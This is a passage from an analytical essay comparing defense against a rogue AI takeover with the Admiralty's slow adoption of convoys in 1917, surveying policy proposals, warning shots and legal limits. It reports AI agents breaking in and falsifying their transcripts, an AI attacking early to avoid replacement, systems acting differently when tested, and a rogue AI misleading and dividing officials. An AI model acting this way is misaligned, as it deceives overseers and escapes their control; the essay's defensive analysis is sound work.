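Halving the delay before the decision prevents a quarter of the losses when harm is constant and 38 percent when it is growing. When harm is growing, halving the rollout time prevents slightly more, so an early decision is not enough if installation takes half a year.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how fast the harm from a rogue AI would grow. The model also leaves out two opposing effects. Protecting some computers could slow the attack's growth, because the AI would have fewer machines to use. But the adversary could adapt and make the defense less effective, as Russia did to Ukraine's interceptor drones by switching to jets.

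Starting early helps most. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes using "adaptation buffers," the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI models, but the cost of matching an ability falls quickly, often within a couple of years. Until then, governments can see what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can train the operators of water and power systems or stockpile protective equipment. In the model, with a three-month buffer, the whole initial delay would pass before any harm began, and the growing loss would fall from 14.4 to about 5.

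Toner says that her argument is about people misusing AI, and that she is much less hopeful about adapting to an AI takeover. A rogue AI might itself be the most advanced model, so there would be no gap between when the dangerous ability first appeared and when it was used. A buffer could still exist if a developer found the ability in a model it could contain, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses in cryptography. Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if AI progress were very fast and several threats arrived within a few years.

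Defenders could also try to slow the growth of the harm. If it doubled every six months instead of every three, the loss in the first row would fall from 14.4 to 9.0, almost as much as if the delay were halved. To do this, Buterin's *d/acc* proposes an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no country could quietly exempt its own.

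Such a pause would require manufacturers to build the mechanism into chips years before anyone needed it. It would also switch off the defenders' own AI systems, while a copy of the rogue AI on a few older computers might keep running. It would work best before an AI escaped, when the main danger was that developers would build something they could not control.

### Whether the early losses are survivable

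Britain lost ships for months in 1917 and could still adopt convoys, because no single month's losses were fatal. If the harm from a rogue AI became irreversible after four months, defenders with a three-month delay and a six-month rollout would have protected 17 percent of their targets by then. Halving the delay would raise the figure to 42 percent. If the harm became irreversible after one month, both figures would be zero, and only defenses already in place could help.

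Partial coverage might also help much less than it did with convoys. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends many overlapping defenses, so that one may stop what another misses. But it warns that this approach fails if an AI can take over by winning in a single area, such as making an exceptionally deadly virus. Defenders would then need complete coverage of that area, which takes nine months in the example, or seven and a half if the delay is halved.

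Buterin thinks that pessimists make such a victory sound too easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately when they are infected could reduce it by a factor of 3, and that strengthening immune systems could reduce it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out.

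But that calculation assumes that everyone has all three defenses. If each one applied to only half of infections, independently of the others, the combined factor would be about 2.9, and each measles patient would still infect about five people. Buterin answers that if an AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, other AI systems could install filters and sensors just as fast. He also argues that the defenses do not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

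That argument is reasonable if several AI systems of similar strength are working for different people. Buterin himself says defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. If the leading systems shared the rogue AI's aims, they could also design filters and sensors that did not work. The comparison with war could therefore fail most badly if the early losses are not survivable, because wartime determination does not help after an irreversible loss.

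### Recognizing the enemy

In 1917 everyone knew who was sinking the ships. A rogue AI's early activity could look like ordinary crime, a software fault or a test going slightly wrong, as the activity of OpenAI's agents did for about eight weeks. This difference supports the pessimists' view, because leaders can't respond to a mortal danger they haven't noticed. A clear warning shot would help a great deal.

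Early writing on AI safety often assumed that there would be no warning shots. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that this assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others. It also argues that almost nobody is working on what to do when a warning comes. According to the forum post on offense and defense, an AI might attack too early because it misjudges its chances, wants something much smaller than control of the world, or expects its developers to replace it. An AI with a 5 percent chance of success now and none after its replacement would have a reason to try, while one that expected a 60 percent chance next year would have a reason to wait.

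*Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view of the most dangerous systems. It argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and developers could blame that system's limitations and offer a smarter AI as the solution.

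These positions are compatible. The July break-in showed that a weaker system can give a warning, but not whether a stronger one would. It is harder to say whether people would act on the warnings they got.

*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that a disaster becomes a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it means. A commenter on that post adds that a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, so what alarms one person looks to another like a minor bug, already fixed, or, as with the June alert at OpenAI, a normal part of a test.

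*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, proposes a more detailed test, in which an effective warning has to be likely to happen, early enough to be useful, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People also have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy has to be ready. For example, a pandemic created with AI would be horrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments would probably want more AI to help fight it.

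An attack's visible disruption seems to matter more than its technical sophistication. The essay contrasts the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States, with earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The Ukrainian attacks were more sophisticated, but they cut power for only hours and left little impression outside the security field.

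The essay concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. By an appropriate response it means restraints on AI development, and it treats a shift toward making society more resilient as a way for a warning to fail. For the adoption of defenses, that shift would be a success. If a cyberattack led every power company to repair its software, for example, the essay would count the warning as a failure even though the companies had adopted a defense.

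The record after Covid is discouraging even by this easier standard. Everyone recognized the danger, and cheap defenses were available. The essay puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths, and says governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air.

American politicians reacted quickly to the July break-in, but ten weeks later they had not agreed on what it meant. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30, but senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained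 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

A crisis can also produce a fast response that has little to do with its cause. The companion website mentions the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which people already in government had wanted for other reasons. The same could happen with AI, for better or worse. After a frightening incident, officials are likely to adopt whichever plan is ready, so who wrote that plan matters a great deal.

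### Who owns what needs defending

In wartime the Admiralty could give orders to merchant ships as well as its own. No one has such authority over all the companies and agencies, thousands of them in many countries, that own the computers, power stations and laboratories a rogue AI might attack. This also favors the pessimists, since the wartime cases went worst where the people in charge had to share or borrow what they needed.

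The law makes the problem worse. According to the forum post on offense and defense, a rogue AI could break into computers, spend stolen money and hire people under false pretenses, while the operator of a defensive AI would be liable for doing the same. A defensive AI could remove an intruder from someone's machines with the owner's permission. Without permission, perhaps only a police system could act, and only if the intruder was breaking the law. The rules would also differ between countries. No one could lawfully stop an AI that gained power without doing anything illegal.

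The defenders would have some advantages of their own, since they could use public money, ask the authorities for help and speak to the public with some credibility. Parliaments can also change the law in an emergency, as they do in wars. But a new law that lets police enter private computers could take weeks to pass and would be dangerous if used carelessly, so it would be better to settle the limits on that power before an emergency.

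The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of relying on emergency powers. They call a government intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For AI this could mean hiring experts to attack the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids to find their weaknesses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue for reducing the harm from AI abilities that have already spread, because restricting those abilities gets harder as more developers acquire them.

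The history of computer security gives this approach some support. For years, programmers have had free tools that find flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could use the tools too, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was not painless, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites when computer worms and similar attacks were new.

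They also explain why governments have done too little to build resilience. It requires legislators, agencies and local operators to work together for years, while the president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Divided control similarly hampered the defense of the American coast in 1942.

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes giving owners a stronger incentive by making the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked why developers should not pay for the damage their systems cause. The two rules would complement each other, since developers control how the AI behaves and owners control how easy their computers are to break into. Neither would help much during an attack, because courts assign blame afterwards.

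### Whether the defense is proven

By April 1917 the Admiralty had solid evidence from the French coal trade that grouping ships protected them. Nobody has comparable evidence about stopping a highly capable rogue AI. Some ordinary measures, such as replacing stolen passwords and shutting down infected machines, have worked against human hackers and against OpenAI's agents, but they may not work against a system that expects them.

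This weakens the comparison with the navies, because officials who hesitated over an untested defense would have a better excuse than Jellicoe had. But they would be no more likely to act in time. They would have to choose between waiting for evidence and relying on a defense that might fail.

A defense can also pass its tests and then fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

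Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to be slow to trust AI with important tasks, partly because of failures like this. They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to raise factory productivity noticeably because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. This caution could help against a rogue AI, because fewer power stations and weapons would already be under AI control, but it would also slow the adoption of AI for defense. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they would not accept the most extreme version of the threat.

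The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives another reason to doubt that AI would speed up the defense as much as optimists hope. Writing when ChatGPT was new, he argued that AI works well where organizations have plenty of reliable data and agree on what they want, but that in war the data are misleading and the goals are disputed. AI systems have improved enormously since then, but officials facing the first serious takeover attempt would still have no earlier ones to learn from, and might still disagree about how much damage to accept to stop it.

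Lindsay recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas objected that its software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against targets whose behavior nobody could know beforehand. In Vietnam, programmers had corrected military software in the field, but a missile attack would be over before they could correct anything. A fast AI attack would pose the same problem. The Admiralty, by contrast, could send out a dozen ships, see what went wrong and try again two weeks later.

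AI defenders can practice against a real attacker, an advantage that Parnas and the Admiralty lacked. A company can run an AI attacker against its defenses thousands of times and fix what fails, while no navy could practice against a real German submarine crew. The tests would be imperfect, since a system might behave differently when it recognized a test, but running them is how today's defenders could most improve their position before a crisis.

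Byrnes is much more pessimistic. According to an AI-generated abstract of his 2022 post, he thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and resilience are all unlikely to solve the problem, and considers three extreme alternatives. The first is to forcibly prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The second is to rely on friendly AI that people can't correct or switch off, and the third is to build a massive defense after an AI catastrophe. The second would give up the control that defending against rogue AI was supposed to protect, and the third assumes that people survive the catastrophe. Byrnes also thinks it unlikely that anyone would carry out these measures.

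### An adversary that can mislead and divide

A rogue AI might be able to interfere with how defenders make decisions, which gives less reason for optimism than any other difference from war. German submarine captains had no access to the Admiralty's meetings, but a rogue AI might gain something close to it if officials relied on AI to summarize intelligence, draft options or check computer logs. It could hide evidence of its own activity, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified parts of their transcripts. It could also give two ministries different accounts of the same attack, or persuade the public that the defenders were the real danger.

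Buterin accepts that his defenses would fail if people lost the will to use them. For the defenses to succeed, he says, the rogue AI must not control every country's police and other physical security, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

To meet the last condition, he suggests giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone facing a very persuasive AI would then have a slightly less capable one as an adviser. He doubts that everyone could have one soon, but thinks it would be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and the staff of important companies. That seems achievable, since many of them already consult several AI systems. But consulting several would help only if they were independent of each other, because three assistants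 built on the same model could all repeat the same false report.

The danger of deception also weakens the part of the optimistic argument that favors concentrating authority. Doing so lets one person act quickly, but it also means the AI needs to mislead fewer people. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over centralized defenses and use them to attack. He would rather make potential victims harder to hurt than build a system for hunting down every threat, a choice similar to escorting merchant ships instead of hunting submarines.

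People also disagree without any help from an adversary, as in the senators' argument about China and the rivalry between the US Army and Navy in 1942. A rogue AI that wanted to delay a response might only have to give each side better evidence for what that side already believed. Officials could make this harder by deciding in advance which measures any one of them may order without the others' consent, such as disconnecting a data center for 24 hours. They could also check the most important reports with people and records that the AI cannot reach.
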